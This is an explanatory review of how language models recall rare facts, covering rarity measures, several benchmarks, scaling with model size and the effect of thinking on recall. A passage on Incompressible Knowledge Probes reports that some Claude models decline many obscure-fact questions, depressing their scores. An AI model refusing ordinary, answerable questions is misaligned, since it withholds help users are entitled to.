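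Evidence for this comes from ElephantBench, a set of questions from *Blind Men and the Elephant* that each have two documented answers. Pan and colleagues wanted a test that took less compute than generating answers and having another model grade them. They put both correct answers into a short natural reply, turned thinking off and computed the perplexity of the answer words alone. When they sorted the questions into five groups by perplexity, Qwen3.6-27B gave fewer complete answers and failed more often in the groups with higher perplexity. All four models they scored also had the lowest average perplexity on questions they had answered completely and the highest on questions they had failed.

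Answer perplexity is therefore a reasonable measure of whether a model can recall a fact, which makes it a doubtful measure of the fact's rarity unless models know all the common facts and no others. Assuming this is circular in a study of how well models know rare facts. If the tail is defined as the facts to which a model assigns the lowest likelihood, that model will do badly on the tail by construction. Using a different model to define the tail reduces this problem only to the extent that the two models have different gaps in their knowledge.

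### Can one proxy stand for all?

In *In Search of the Long-Tail*, Li and colleagues argue that the choice of proxy model hardly matters. They found that InstructGPT and three Llama models agreed on six rules, and they infer that a universal distribution of natural language exists and that any good model approximates it.

The comparison supports a narrower conclusion, because it consists of plots of whole sets and includes no correlation or other measure of agreement. Two models could rank the sets alike and still give different results for many statements within them, as two sizes of GPT-2 did in Godbole and Jia's work.

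Li and colleagues also biased the sample when they built the statements, because they ranked candidate terms with the original 7-billion-parameter Llama and kept improbable ones for the rare set and probable ones for the common set. This same Llama is one of the three models in the comparison, so its agreement is close to guaranteed, and the other two are its successors. InstructGPT's agreement with Llama's selection is more informative because InstructGPT comes from a different developer. It is evidence that the sets differ in a way that is not peculiar to one model, at least when the selection pushes them towards opposite extremes.

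Agreement between the models still does not show that their likelihoods reflect how common a fact is in written language. Both developers relied heavily on web pages, books and Wikipedia. Judged by the likelihoods of any such model, a fact that local newspapers printed for decades but nobody digitised would look rare, and a claim that thousands of websites copied from each other would look common. Li and colleagues did not count how often their facts appear in any training text, but they suggest doing so in future experiments.

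Models can also share errors that do not come from the data. Nobody knows the true probability of an English sentence, so LeBrun, Sordoni and O'Donnell (2022) built artificial languages in which they could compute it (*Evaluating Distributional Distortion in Neural Language Modeling*). They trained a GPT-2 model on 1.5 million sentences from the web and defined the language as that model's output. They then trained new models on a million sentences from this language and compared these models' probabilities with the true ones on 500,000 fresh sentences.

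The new models gave most sentences too little probability, and the shortfall grew as the sentences became rarer. They gave too much probability to rare ill-formed strings, which LeBrun and colleagues made by corrupting sentences, rather than to common sentences. More training data reduced the underestimate but did not remove it. Transformers and LSTMs, an older and quite different design, erred in the same direction, so comparing their estimates would not have revealed the error.

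If this pattern holds for larger models, a head–tail gap in rarity scores overstates the true difference, because the rare set loses more probability than the common set. Well-formed rare statements also become harder to tell apart from garbled ones. For sentences in its own training set, however, GPT-2 came to match the true probabilities almost perfectly, whether the sentences were common or rare. Of two equally rare statements, a proxy may therefore give the higher score to the one it was trained on.

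The naming part is probably less reliable than the link part. Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) show in *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity* that next-token probabilities are harder to learn when many continuations are plausible. In their simplified model, the number of contexts a network's output layer can store falls in proportion to 1/k, where k is the number of equally likely next tokens. They also compared the 1-billion- and 13-billion-parameter versions of OLMo-2 on real text. Among contexts of similar frequency, the two versions differed more where more continuations were plausible. Hundreds of names could fill the blank in "a company with a branch in the ___ Region", whereas few words could plausibly follow "Tarapacá is in South".

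*LongTail-Swap* gives another reason for caution about treating models as interchangeable. It tests whether small models prefer a sentence that uses a rare word correctly over one that misuses it, with rarity measured by counting the word's occurrences in the models' training text. It reports that scores varied much more between model designs on rare words than on frequent ones. The models in each comparison were trained on the same 10 or 100 million words of text, so different data cannot explain the variation. This matters because a proxy has to be dependable in the tail, although these collections are very small by current standards and the test measures the use of words rather than knowledge of facts.

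A better test of agreement would score the same individual statements with many models. *Mapping 1,000+ Language Models via the Log-Likelihood Vector* (2025) describes a way to compare the scores. It puts log-likelihoods in a table with a row for each model and a column for each text, then subtracts the average of each row and each column. This removes each model's general level and each text's general difficulty, leaving the models' disagreement about particular texts. Applying this method to true statements from a single template, with known counts in the training text, could show how far a rarity score depends on the choice of proxy.

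### Counting in the training text

Counting how often a fact appears in text avoids using likelihood as a proxy for rarity. Search tools such as infini-gram report how many times an exact string occurs in open collections of trillions of tokens. The count does not depend on what any model has learned, but it changes with the wording of the search. A search for "Green Bay was incorporated in 1854" misses a page that says the city received its charter that year.

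Searching for the entities instead of the sentence avoids this problem. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) counts a fact as present whenever both of its entities occur in the same sentence. This should find fewer irrelevant passages than Kandpal and colleagues' method, which only requires both to occur in the same document, but it misses sentences that use "she" or "the city" for one of them. It also counts sentences that deny the fact or describe a different relation between the entities. For example, a sentence about Twain's lecture in Vienna would count as evidence that he lived there.

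Pan and colleagues come closer to counting the fact itself. For each of two conflicting answers, they counted the supporting documents in a public collection, excluding those they had used to build the question. Models more often gave both answers when the less common one had more support. Pan and colleagues treat this as only an association, because the developers of most of the tested models do not disclose their training text.

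A low count, like a low likelihood, may indicate a false sentence as well as a rare fact. *Beyond Math and Code* (2026) uses counts of how often entities occur together to reward models for factual sentences during training, and reports an audit of 700 sentences grouped by this count. Of the sentences with a count of 20 or more, 81% were correct, compared with 24% of those with a count of zero. Someone who collected the zero-count sentences would therefore get about three false ones for every true one. *Beyond Math and Code* acknowledges that such rewards can penalise rare facts and favour false claims about familiar entities.

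A count also gives the same score, zero, to every sentence that a collection lacks. LeBrun and colleagues give the example of a sentence in which someone has filled a pond in Montreal's Parc Lafontaine with Diet Coke. It has probably never occurred in any collection, and neither has a string of nonsense words, but the first is far more probable as English. A likelihood can reflect that difference, and it can also distinguish between facts that a collection happens to lack.

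Each measure can make a rare fact look common or a common fact look rare.

| Measure | When a rare fact looks common | When a common fact looks rare |
|---|---|---|
| Log-likelihood under a proxy | The proxy has learned the fact, or the sentence follows a familiar pattern | The wording is unusual |
| Count of an exact string | Many pages copy one source | Writers use other wordings |
| Count of entities occurring together | The entities meet for other reasons | Texts use pronouns or other names |
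| Page views of the subject | The subject is famous for something else | People seldom look up an everyday subject |

These errors have different causes, so likelihood and co-occurrence count are more informative together than either is alone. If a statement has a low likelihood but a high count, its wording is worth checking. A high likelihood with a low count suggests an easily guessed attribute of an obscure entity, as in the Stifter example. When the training text is secret, public word counts can still be useful. White and Arase took their word frequencies from a general resource rather than any model's training data, and the average likelihood still fell steadily as frequency fell in every base model they tested.

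### Tuned models and missing probabilities

Most models that people use have gone through instruction tuning, which is further training to follow requests and answer helpfully. A base model's probabilities estimate how text continues in the training collection. After tuning, they reflect how an assistant should reply, and the model often concentrates its probability on fewer answers. A plain statement about a Chilean region may then score low because assistants seldom reply with a bare sentence, or because the text lacks the formatting that marks a conversation.

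InstructGPT, the proxy in *In Search of the Long-Tail*, is a tuned model. The original Llama is not, and its results agree with InstructGPT's, which suggests that tuning did not reverse the order of common and rare sets for those six rules, though it may have changed the size of δ. Zucchet and colleagues avoid the issue by using versions of OLMo-2 from before any such training. Pan and colleagues wanted to know what tuned models could recall, so they placed the answers in each model's own conversation format. A base model is the safer choice for measuring rarity, since the reference distribution is written text, not assistants' replies.

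Some providers return no probabilities, or none for text that the user supplies. Researchers can still measure the rarity of statements from these providers' models by scoring them with an open base model, because the model that scores a statement need not be the one that wrote it. They can also use corpus counts and page views, which require no access to a model.

Repeated sampling instead measures how readily the closed model itself produces a statement. The researcher sends the same request many times and counts how often a given entity appears. If it never appears in 3,000 independent attempts, its rate is probably below one in a thousand (the upper limit of a 95% confidence interval is about 3 divided by the number of attempts). Lowering that limit to one in 100,000 would take about 300,000 requests in which the entity never appears. Even then, the result would apply only to one prompt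 and one set of sampling options, and the model's rate can differ greatly from how often people write the fact down.

Asking the model to rate the rarity of a statement takes much less work, but the answer depends on more than the model's stored knowledge. Hu and colleagues point out that a model can wrongly answer a question such as "Is this sentence grammatical?" because it handles the word "grammatical" badly. Training on text also does not give a model a record of how many times each fact appeared, so its rating may rest on how obscure the names look.

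## How much worse do models do on rare facts?

Models answer fewer questions correctly as facts get rarer, whichever measure of rarity researchers use. The drop in accuracy ranges from about two percentage points to more than ninety across tests, partly because researchers choose questions and score answers differently.

### Early measurements

Kandpal and colleagues grouped the questions in TriviaQA and Natural Questions by how many training documents were relevant to each one. The largest version of BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered about 25% of the TriviaQA questions with around ten relevant documents and more than 55% of those with around 10,000.

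On Natural Questions, people who could consult Wikipedia did best on the questions with few relevant documents, which suggests that questions about rare facts are not otherwise harder. Kandpal and colleagues also trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages. They then picked 100 TriviaQA questions at each of ten levels of document count, deleted every relevant document for those questions, and trained a second model on what was left. The deletions removed about 30% of the collection. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that had originally had many relevant documents, and both did badly on questions that had always had few. This is good evidence that the relevant documents cause the higher accuracy.

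Accuracy on rare questions rose only slowly with model size. Kandpal and colleagues extrapolated that a model like BLOOM would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to be competitive on questions with few relevant documents.

Models also did worse on rare facts in PopQA, a set of about 14,000 questions that Mallen and colleagues made by putting Wikidata triples into templates. The questions cover 16 kinds of relation, such as occupation and place of birth. GPT-3 answered 35% of them correctly. On the 4,000 questions with the least popular subjects, it got 19% right, while open models with 6 billion and 20 billion parameters got 15% and 16%. The larger models had improved mainly on popular subjects, so scale seemed to help little with rare facts.

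*Head-to-Tail* tested GPT-4 on about 18,000 questions, telling it to reply "unsure" when it did not know. GPT-4 correctly answered about 40% of the questions about head entities, 33% of those about the middle group and 19% of those about the tail.

### Seven tiers of obscurity

More recent tests show that the largest models can answer many questions that GPT-4 could not. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, by Bojie Li of Pine AI, sorts 1,400 questions into seven tiers of 200. The questions include what the capital of Norway is (tier 1), what year the Battle of Hastings took place (tier 3), when the town of Eliot in Maine was founded (tier 5) and which country contains Tadekho Hill (tier 7; the answer is Canada).

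Six reference models determine the tiers. They range from a Qwen model with half a billion parameters up to Gemini 3.1 Pro. A question belongs to tier 4, for example, if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third does not. Tier 7 contains the questions that all six miss. The paper drops any question that a weaker reference model gets right and a stronger one gets wrong, since this usually means the answer is ambiguous.

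In the three hardest tiers, every question comes from Wikidata or from publication records of computer scientists. When a question is about a scientist, the model must give the person's subfield and one associated paper, system, institution or co-author. The right subfield alone earns half a point. A refusal scores zero, the same as a wrong answer. A model's overall accuracy is the average of its seven tier scores.

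The table shows percentage scores for seven of the 201 models on the 1,311 questions left after an audit removed ambiguous and faulty ones.

| Model | Tier 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 100 | 100 | 99 | 96 | 95 | 67 | 20 | 82.6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 99 | 99 | 99 | 94 | 91 | 60 | 20 | 80.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99 | 100 | 99 | 95 | 82 | 58 | 22 | 79.5 |
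| DeepSeek V4 Pro, thinking | 100 | 99 | 97 | 96 | 84 | 46 | 18 | 77.3 |
| GPT-4 | 99 | 99 | 97 | 82 | 67 | 26 | 9 | 68.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 99 | 100 | 94 | 81 | 41 | 13 | 5 | 61.9 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97 | 96 | 51 | 26 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 39.2 |

All seven models do almost equally well on the first two tiers. Llama 3.1 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, loses nearly half its accuracy at tier 3, whereas GPT-5.5 stays above 90% until tier 6. On tier 6, GPT-5.5 answers more than twice as many questions as GPT-4, so models have become much better at rare facts since 2023.

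Claude Opus 4.8 often declines to answer, so its lower score than GPT-4 does not show that it knows less. The effect of refusals is clearest in two older Claude models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet declined 15% of tier 5 questions and scored 72.6% overall, while Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of them and scored 51.1% overall. Other low scores in the table may also partly reflect refusals.

Tier 7 scores are doubtful for the opposite reason. SmolLM2-360M, a tiny model that scores only 54% on tier 2, scores 18% on tier 7, almost as much as GPT-5.5. It is unlikely to have learned such obscure facts, so it probably gets most of these points by guessing countries and subfields. GPT-5 nano, which usually declines to answer when it doesn't know, scores 1%. The paper warns that some tier 7 points come from lucky guesses and that nine of the questions are too easy for the tier.

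Part of the fall in scores also comes from how the questions were chosen. Each tier is defined by the failures of the reference model for the tier below, so that model is bound to do badly on it. Kimi K2.5, the reference model for tier 5, scores 92% on that tier and 21% on tier 6. The tiers therefore measure how difficult questions are for models, and rarity is only one possible reason for the difficulty.

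### Comparison with page views and citations

*Incompressible Knowledge Probes* also compares its results with measures of popularity that do not depend on any model. For each of 345 computer scientists, it averages the scores of 140 models on the question about that person to get a recognition rate. The rate rises from 7% for scientists with fewer than 100 citations to 59% for those with 10,000 or more. The rank correlation between citations and recognition is 0.575, so many well-cited scientists are unknown to most models.

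Some of the remaining variation comes from names. At similar citation counts, models recognised 22.6% of scientists with common East Asian names and 44.6% of those with distinctive names. If several people share a name, a model has to learn from text that mixes them up. Databases mix them up too. Of 20 scientists examined more closely, three who seemed famous but unrecognised had been credited with the citations of namesakes in other fields.

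For questions from Wikidata, recognition correlates with the number of Wikipedia language editions that cover the entity (0.50). It correlates more strongly with English page views (0.77), but page-view data covered only 78 questions.

Recall depends on the kind of fact as well as the fame of the entity. For entities with articles in at most five language editions, models recalled 30% of names and 26% of founding years. For those with articles in 16 or more, they recalled 73% of names but only 47% of founding years. That is slightly below the 53% of founding years they recalled for entities in between, though the most prominent group contained only 39 questions.

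Recognition of founding years was 31 points lower for towns and other places than the number of language editions would predict, and 20 points higher for academic journals. The paper's explanation is that bibliographies constantly repeat journal titles and publication dates, whereas a town's founding year usually appears only in the history section of its article.

### How accuracy grows with size

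Across 93 open models with known sizes, from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters, overall accuracy follows a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of size:

accuracy = 0.242 + 0.159 × log₁₀ N

N is the number of parameters in billions. The formula predicts an accuracy of 39% for a model with 8 billion parameters, 54% for 80 billion and 70% for 800 billion, so each tenfold increase adds about 16 points. The R² of the fit is 0.91, so size accounts for 91% of the variation in accuracy between these models.

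Many of the larger models are mixtures of experts, which use only some of their parameters for each token. Total parameter count predicts these models' accuracy better (R² 0.67) than the number of parameters used per token (R² 0.41). Facts seem to be stored across the whole model, including in parameters not used for a given token.

The slope of the line depends a lot on how the paper builds its tiers. In principle, a reference model answers everything up to its own tier and nothing above it, so each successive reference model adds one tier out of seven, or 14.3 points. The first five reference models span a 2,000-fold range of sizes in four steps, so they alone would give a slope of about 17 points per tenfold increase in size, close to the fitted 16.

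Models from other developers mostly fall near the same line, however, even though the design does not guarantee it. When each model was left out in turn and its size was estimated from its accuracy, the typical estimate was off by a factor of about 1.5, and 72% were within a factor of two.

In *Sanity-checking "Incompressible Knowledge Probes"*, a 2026 LessWrong post, researchers Sturb and LawrenceC independently reran the code for the paper's first version. Accuracy still rose in proportion to the logarithm of model size, with a slope of about 0.15 in every reasonable subset of models. But R² varied from 0.78 to 0.92 depending on the scoring, and the size estimates for closed models proved unreliable. The first version had put GPT-5.5 at 9.7 trillion parameters, and their corrections reduced this to about 1.5 trillion, which they do not trust either. The paper's revised version gives 4.7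 trillion, with a 90% interval from 1.5 to 15.1 trillion.

Sturb and LawrenceC also found that about a quarter of the questions about scientists were ambiguous, because at least two researchers with 50 or more citations shared the name. A model that describes the wrong researcher gets no credit. The revised version removed 59 of these questions, but Sturb and LawrenceC had flagged 86, so some of the hard-tier scores in the table may still be a little too low.

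### Why facts may not compress

A model that has learned the rules of addition can work out sums it has never seen. No rule gives the founding year of Eliot, Maine, so a model has to store it. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* argues that, for this reason, better training methods can fit more skill into a model of a given size, but not more facts. If so, new models should beat old ones of the same size on reasoning tests but only match them on obscure facts.

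The paper tests this on 100 open models released between September 2023 and June 2026. At a fixed model size, accuracy rose by 0.13 percentage points per month, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If ability per parameter doubled every three and a half months, as a published estimate based on other tests suggests, accuracy would have risen by 1.29 points per month. Scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, rose by about 2 points per month at a fixed model size.

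The flat trend held up in all of Sturb and LawrenceC's checks of the first version. Slow progress is still possible, since the 95% confidence interval extends up to 0.33 points per month, or 4 points a year. A model would gain about as much from having 1.8 times as many parameters. If newer open models decline to answer more often, as some newer Claude models do, refusals could also hide an increase in what they know.

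The argument also depends on how much a model can store. The paper cites one study that estimates capacity at about 2 bits per parameter and another that estimates it at about 3.6, and it uses a range of 2 to 4. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A founding year that could be any year from 1500 to 2025 takes about 9 bits, because 2⁹ is 512, which is close to the number of possible years.

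The model must also store which town the year belongs to. The table below assumes, for illustration, that a complete fact takes 100 bits, including the name and the relation.

| Parameters | Capacity in bits | Capacity in gigabytes | Facts at 100 bits each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 billion | 16–32 billion | 2–4 | 160–320 million |
| 80 billion | 160–320 billion | 20–40 | 1.6–3.2 billion |
| 1 trillion | 2–4 trillion | 250–500 | 20–40 billion |

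On these figures, storing the founding years of a million towns would take 25 to 50 million parameters, less than 1% of Llama 3.1 8B. Yet that model scores 3% on tier 5, where many of the questions are of this kind, so a lack of space for these particular facts cannot be the reason for the low score.

Models also miss rare facts because these facts share capacity with everything else in the training text, including grammar, skills and far more common facts, and because a rare fact may appear there only once or twice. The figure of 2 bits per parameter applies to artificial facts under ideal training. The paper cites another estimate that memorising every fact in Wikidata would take about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data. The storage calculation therefore gives a minimum size for a model that has correctly recalled a given number of facts, but it can't be used to predict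 which facts a model of a given size will recall.

### Questions with two documented answers

ElephantBench, published in August 2026, tests whether models can give every documented answer to each of 1,094 questions, such as both birth dates for Mother Teresa. Pan and colleagues tested 32 models without documents or search. They counted a reply as complete if it contained every verified answer and as partial if it contained only some. A reply failed if it contained no verified answer or included a wrong one.

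| Model | Complete | Partial | Failed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 52.4% | 45.3% | 2.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.4% | 47.4% | 2.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 50.2% | 47.2% | 2.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 44.2% | 50.5% | 5.4% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 32.3% | 59.2% | 8.5% |
| Qwen3.5-2B | 1.7% | 17.0% | 81.4% |

Even the best model gave all the verified answers to only slightly more than half of the questions. It failed outright on just 2.4% and answered the rest partially.

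The larger of the two Qwen models fails far less often than the smaller one, but most of its replies are partial. As models grow, they thus become able to give one of the two answers long before they can give both.

These two steps relate differently to the number of documents supporting each answer. In Pan and colleagues' document counts, one standard deviation more support for the more common answer went with a failure rate 10 points lower and a partial-reply rate 14 points higher. The same increase for the less common answer went with a complete-reply rate 15 points higher and a partial-reply rate 15 points lower.

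Results also varied by subject. Averaged over all the models, 38.7% of replies to questions about people, organisations and events were complete, compared with 6.2% for consumer products and services. Part of the difference may be because Wikipedia covers the first group thoroughly and developers often repeat Wikipedia in training.

A model that gives a partial reply may still have some knowledge of the second answer. It may treat one date as the accepted one and leave out the other, as many well-informed people would. Pan and colleagues describe two cases in which thinking had this effect, turning a complete reply into a partial one. But thinking generally helped the larger models. It raised GPT-5.6 Sol's share of complete replies by 14 points, while slightly lowering the share for the two smallest Qwen3.5 models.

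Different models also missed different answers. Picking the best of the 32 models' replies to each question would give complete replies to 81.2% of the questions and no failures. For the remaining 206 questions, no model gave every verified answer.

### A test based on likelihood

The results so far measure rarity by document counts, popularity or the performance of other models. LINT, the data set from *In Search of the Long-Tail* that includes the Tarapacá statement, uses likelihood. Each statement has a premise and a conclusion, and the model must decide whether the conclusion follows. The researchers tested models on 1,925 common and 1,856 rare statements that human judges had checked.

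The test used 13 questions for each statement, because models are sometimes biased towards a particular answer regardless of content. Some questions ask whether the conclusion follows from the premise, and others ask whether it contradicts the premise. Some use the opposite conclusion, so the right answer changes from "yes" to "no". A model got credit for a statement only if it answered all 13 questions correctly.

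GPT-4 got credit for 23.64% of the common statements and 18.66% of the rare ones, a fall of 5 points, or 21% in relative terms. The other two models scored so low that we can learn little from their falls. ChatGPT went from 2.62% to 1.28%, and Llama 2 70B from 0.56% to 0.27%. People who could use search engines scored 83.12% on common statements and 82.44% on rare ones.

The comparison with people is uneven because they answered only one question per statement. The all-or-nothing rule also magnifies small differences between models. If a model had an independent 90% chance of answering each question correctly, it would get all 13 right 25% of the time. At 88%, that falls to 19%, so a drop of 2 points per question could produce a result much like GPT-4's. Real errors are not independent, because a model that misunderstands a statement tends to miss several of its questions, but the averages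 over all 13 questions still show a much smaller fall than the all-or-nothing scores. The table gives GPT-4's scores in per cent under both methods.

| Type of statement | All 13 right, common | All 13 right, rare | Average, common | Average, rare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural properties | 9.23 | 7.21 | 67.07 | 63.40 |
| Time | 36.91 | 28.11 | 83.14 | 78.97 |
| Outcomes and effects | 41.16 | 33.43 | 81.79 | 80.19 |
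| Location | 2.86 | 3.37 | 68.90 | 67.07 |

On average, GPT-4 scored 1.6 to 4.2 points lower on rare statements than on common ones, a relative drop of 2% to 5.5%. These averages are also fairer to compare with the human scores. For common statements about time, people scored 84.69%, only slightly above GPT-4's 83.14%. They had a clear lead on natural properties, scoring 82.31%.

Location is the only domain where GPT-4 did better on rare statements under the strict rule. Its score went from 2 of 70 common statements to 3 of 89 rare ones, a rise too small to be meaningful, and the domain's average fell. People did worse on rare statements here too, falling from 75.71% to 67.42%. The researchers suggest that some of the facts, such as which countries ban a particular food, are hard to find online.

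The test requires less recall than the others because the question supplies all the names. A model only has to judge whether "Tarapacá" goes with "South America", not produce either name. But o1's accuracy fell much further on Toroghi and colleagues' yes-or-no questions, so the format alone cannot explain the small drop on LINT. The rare terms in LINT, such as hepatitis, may be less obscure.

Some of GPT-4's errors on LINT have little to do with knowledge. In one example, the premise gives a person's age as 17 years and 8 months, and the conclusion is that this person cannot drink bourbon. GPT-4 answered that the conclusion does not follow, because the legal drinking age depends on the country. This answer is wrong according to the answer key.

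## When a model fails on a rare fact, is the fact missing or out of reach?

When a model gives a wrong answer about a rare fact, the fact may be missing from its weights, or it may be stored there but not recalled in response to the question. Accuracy scores count both failures the same way, but the remedies differ. A missing fact calls for more training text or a larger model, while a stored fact might be recalled with a better prompt, more thinking before the answer, or another way of choosing among candidate answers.

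Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, distinguished missing facts from facts a model holds but fails to recall. They used only the models' outputs, so the method works even when a model's weights and training text are secret. A model that holds a fact should be able to produce it when given the text that originally surrounded it. If the model completes the original sentence correctly but fails a plain question about the same fact, the problem is recall. In the strongest models they tested, all from 2025, most failures were of this kind.

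### How WikiProfile tests a fact

The WikiProfile test set contains 2,150 facts from the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia articles, with ten questions for each fact. Gemini 2.5 Pro did most of the construction. From 10,000 sampled pages, it picked facts that seemed hard to guess and unlikely to change, wrote the questions, and used Google Search to discard any with more than one answer.

One fact is that the bassist Bobby Paterson formed the Scottish band Love and Money with three former members of the band Friends Again. The table paraphrases the questions about this fact.

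| What the questions measure | Number | Form |
|---|---|---|
| Encoding | 2 | The article's opening, cut off just before Paterson's name; the same opening with a question in place of the last sentence |
| Recall, direct | 2 | Which bassist formed Love and Money with three members of Friends Again? |
| Recall, reverse | 2 | Which band did Bobby Paterson form with three members of Friends Again? |
| Recognition | 4 | The four recall questions with four options each |

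The two direct questions differ only in wording, as do the two reverse questions. In each pair, one question stays close to the article's wording and the other is phrased the way an ordinary user might ask it.

Each model answers every question eight times, and a second model grades the responses. The grade of a question q is

g(q) = c / (c + i)

where c is the number of correct responses and i the number of incorrect ones. Refusals and partly correct responses do not count. Two definitions follow:

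- A model *encodes* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for at least one of the two encoding questions.
- A model *knows* a fact if g(q) > 0.5 for all four recall questions.

Thinking is always off for the encoding questions, because a model could otherwise work out the answer from other facts. The recall questions run once with thinking and once without. The results place each fact in one of five profiles:

- **Encoding failure:** the model does not encode the fact and does not know it, even with thinking.
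- **Recall failure:** the model encodes the fact but does not know it, even with thinking.
- **Recall with thinking:** the model encodes the fact but knows it only with thinking.
- **Direct recall:** the model encodes the fact and knows it without thinking.
- **Inference without encoding:** the model does not encode the fact but gets it right with thinking, perhaps by deduction or an educated guess.

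### What the models held and what they could recall

Calderon and colleagues profiled 13 models. The table gives the percentage of facts in each profile for six of them.

| Model | Encoding failure | Recall failure | Recall with thinking | Direct recall | Inference without encoding |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 1.6 | 10.9 | 14.9 | 72.2 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5 | 4.0 | 12.2 | 21.5 | 61.6 | 0.8 |
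| GPT-5.2 | 6.8 | 17.6 | 17.9 | 56.6 | 1.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.1 | 19.6 | 10.3 | 65.7 | 0.3 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 23.1 | 31.6 | 8.6 | 36.2 | 0.5 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 85.2 | 13.0 | 0.5 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

Gemini 3 Pro encodes 98% of the facts and GPT-5 encodes 95%. Without thinking, Gemini 3 Pro encodes but fails to recall 26% of all the facts, and GPT-5 does the same for 34%. Thinking reduces these figures to 11% and 12%. Even then, recall failures outnumber encoding failures by nearly seven to one for Gemini 3 Pro and three to one for GPT-5.

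In the Gemma 3 family, encoding failures fall from 85% to 23% as the model grows from 1 billion to 27 billion parameters, while recall failures rise from 13% to 32%. A model can only fail to recall facts it has encoded, and the smallest model has encoded very few, so the rise does not show that larger models are worse at recall.

Calderon and colleagues ranked facts by the page views of their source articles, then compared the top fifth (popular) with the bottom fifth (rare). These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro.

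| | Popular facts | Rare facts |
|---|---|---|
| Encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Directly recalled, as a share of encoded facts | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Recalled directly or with thinking, as a share of encoded facts | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that the model encodes and directly recalls 84% of all popular facts and 60% of all rare ones, a gap of 24 points. If it recalled encoded rare facts as often as encoded popular ones, the gap would shrink to 4 points. By this measure, weaker recall accounts for about five sixths of the model's disadvantage on rare facts.

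The finding is compatible with Kandpal and colleagues' experiment, in which deleting relevant documents from the training text lowered accuracy. A fact that appears in many documents also appears in many wordings and contexts, which may make it both more likely to be stored and easier to recall.

### How the definitions affect the gap

Knowing a fact is defined more strictly than encoding it, because a model has to pass all four questions to know a fact but only at least one of two to encode it. Suppose a model had an independent 90% chance of passing any question, with or without the surrounding text. It would encode 1 − 0.1² = 99% of facts but know only 0.9⁴ = 66% of them. These figures are close to the real ones for the strongest models, even though the surrounding text makes no difference in this example.

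The same arithmetic can also produce the pattern for popularity. If the model had a 93% chance of answering each question correctly for popular facts and 77% for rare ones, it would count as encoding 99.5% of the popular facts and 94.7% of the rare ones, but as knowing only 75% and 35%. A moderate difference in difficulty therefore looks small under the lenient rule for encoding and large under the strict rule for knowing.

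The example overstates the problem because real answers about the same fact are not independent. A model that fails one question often fails the others too. Calderon and colleagues also repeated their analysis with other pass marks, including 0.99, and reached the same conclusions, but the difference between "one of two" and "all four" remains. A cleaner comparison would use one question from each set, the direct question with the article's opening before it and the same question without the opening.

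The surrounding text may also help a model guess by narrowing the possibilities, though it never contains the answer. Gemma 3 1B passes the encoding test for only 14% of the facts, so a weak model can rarely guess the answer from these clues alone. A stronger model can make better use of the same clues, and some of the 95–98% of facts it passes may be skilled guesses.

The results with thinking are better evidence of recall failure because they do not depend on the encoding test. Thinking does not change the weights, so if a model passes all four questions about a fact with thinking but fails at least one without it, the weights must already have held the fact or enough related information to infer it. GPT-5 shows this pattern on about a fifth of the facts.

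### Why thinking helps with one-step questions

Thinking can help a model recall a fact, even though recall does not obviously require several steps, as a mathematics problem does. In models trained to think, it recovered 40–65% of the facts that they encoded but did not directly recall, compared with 5–20% of the facts they did not encode. It also helped most where direct recall was weakest. For Gemini 3 Pro, it added 20 points to the recall of rare facts and 11 points to that of popular ones.

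Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, found a similar benefit in other models. When they forced three open models to skip their thinking, accuracy on two standard sets of closed-book questions fell by an average of 6.9 points. On TriviaQA, GPT-OSS-20B fell from 60.1% to 45.2%, while a model with 1.5 billion parameters lost less than a point.

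Calderon and colleagues tested whether thinking helps only by making answers more varied, so that a correct one turns up more often by luck. They checked how consistent the eight responses to each question were. Models trained to think gave the correct answer more reliably when they thought, which added variety alone would not explain. The Gemma 3 models, which have no such training and were only instructed to reason step by step, more often gave at least one correct response in eight but less often gave correct responses consistently. An instruction may therefore not be enough to get the full benefit of thinking.

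In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated what happens during the thinking. They used models whose thinking can be switched on and off, and tested them on two sets of 1,000 questions. One was SimpleQA Verified, which contains difficult questions of many kinds. The other was a selection from EntityQuestions about authors, spouses, manufacturers and record labels.

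They first measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct. All three models still did better with thinking at k = 100, and in some cases the advantage had grown. If thinking only made likely answers likelier, its advantage should have shrunk as k grew, because repeated sampling would find those answers anyway. Thinking also helped no more on the questions labelled as needing several steps or some reasoning, although there were few of these.

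**Extra computation.** A model does a fixed amount of computation per token, so longer thinking gives it more computation before it answers. To test whether the extra computation helps regardless of what the thinking contains, Gekhman and colleagues replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's thinking with the sentence "Let me think.", repeated to the same length as the original. The table shows the accuracy of single answers.

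| | SimpleQA Verified | EntityQuestions |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking off | 20.6% | 45.7% |
| Repeated filler sentence | 26.2% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary thinking | 27.9% | 56.9% |

Meaningless text seems to provide most of the improvement in single answers, though the comparison is approximate because the last row leaves out 25 questions from the first set and 39 from the second. A single copy of the sentence helped less than many copies, so better performance in thinking mode does not fully explain the improvement. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit grew with more filler up to about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

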